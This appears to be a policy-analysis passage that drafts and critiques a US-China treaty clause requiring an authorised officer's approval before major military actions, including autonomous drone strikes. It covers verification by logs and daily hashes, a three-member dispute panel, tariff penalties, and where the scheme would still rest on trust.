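| Part | Draft wording | Checkable today | Resting on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | Neither party will begin a major military action until an authorised officer has approved it. | Whether a large attack took place | Whether an officer approved it first |
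| Major military action | Any use of a nuclear weapon; any attack on the other party's territory, forces or satellites; any attack that releases 50 or more uncrewed weapons in 24 hours. Automatic defence against incoming missiles is exempt. | Most physical attacks | Cyberattacks that nobody can trace |
| Approval | The officer must know the targets, or the area and types of target, and the expected civilian harm, and must be free to refuse. Approval lasts 24 hours. | Nothing | Whether the officer really considered the decision |
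| Records | Each party logs the officer, the order, the time and the software version, and keeps the log for ten years. Every day it sends the other party a hash of the log. | Arrival of the hash; later changes to the log | Whether the log is true and complete |
| Consultation | The accused party acknowledges a complaint within 24 hours, explains itself within 7 days and sends officials to a meeting within 14. | All of it | Whether the explanation is honest |
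| Judge | A panel of three decides by majority within 60 days. Its finding stands unless both governments reject it. | All of it | Whether the members are independent |
| Duration | Five years, renewable, with six months' notice of withdrawal. The duty to keep old records continues. | Notice and renewal | Whether old records survive |

Under the definition of approval, a general may release 100 drones that choose their own targets, but only within the area, types of target and time that the order covers. A stricter draft could require a decision on every target, but both armed forces would be more likely to reject it, and outsiders would find it even harder to check.

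Governments could send complaints over the incident channel announced in September. Each government would name one member of the panel, and those two would choose a chair from a list of neutral experts agreed at signing. If they failed to choose within five days, or a government named nobody, the empty seats would be filled by lot from the same list. The panel would see only the disputed entry in the log. Refusing to show it would count as a breach, so the accused government could not win by withholding it.

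The consequences would depend on the offence:

- A late or incomplete record has to be corrected within 30 days.
- After an unapproved action that it reports within 48 hours, a party takes that type of weapon out of service until it has explained the fault, and pays for the damage.
- After an unapproved action that a party conceals, the other may suspend a third of its agreed tariff concessions for a year.
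- After a second concealed action, it may suspend all of them.

Washington and Beijing already have trade concessions they could withdraw as a penalty. In September they agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to The Korea Times, so withdrawing a third would affect goods worth $10 billion. Each side could impose the same penalty without making AI more dangerous, and incident warnings would continue while it was in force. The threat would be weak if one government had already withdrawn the concessions in an ordinary trade dispute.

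These penalties suit incidents involving a stray drone or a faulty ship better than they suit a war. If an unapproved attack killed thousands of people, the injured country would not wait 60 days for a panel or accept a tariff as a sufficient response. The clause would be most useful in a crisis that has not yet become a war, when one side needs to show quickly that an attack was an accident.

A government could still lie in its records. A daily hash prevents it from rewriting its log after a complaint arrives. But if an attack takes place at noon and the hash goes out at midnight, the army has 12 hours to invent an approval. An officer could also sign orders without reading them.

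The two governments could follow the tanker rules and make part of the duty about equipment rather than conduct. They could require a physical arming switch on certain weapons and show it to each other's inspectors. But an army could wire or program a weapon to bypass its switch, whereas a shipowner cannot remove ballast tanks that way, so the display would prove only that the switch existed on that day.

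Neither government is likely to welcome a panel reviewing its military operations. The United States rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 ruling on its actions against Nicaragua, and China rejected the 2016 arbitration ruling on the South China Sea. The two governments could drop the panel and still adopt the definitions, daily hashes and deadlines. An accuser would then judge the reply for itself, as governments did under the nuclear treaties. If they dropped the records as well, the accused could offer only its word, and nobody could recreate the missing log after an attack.
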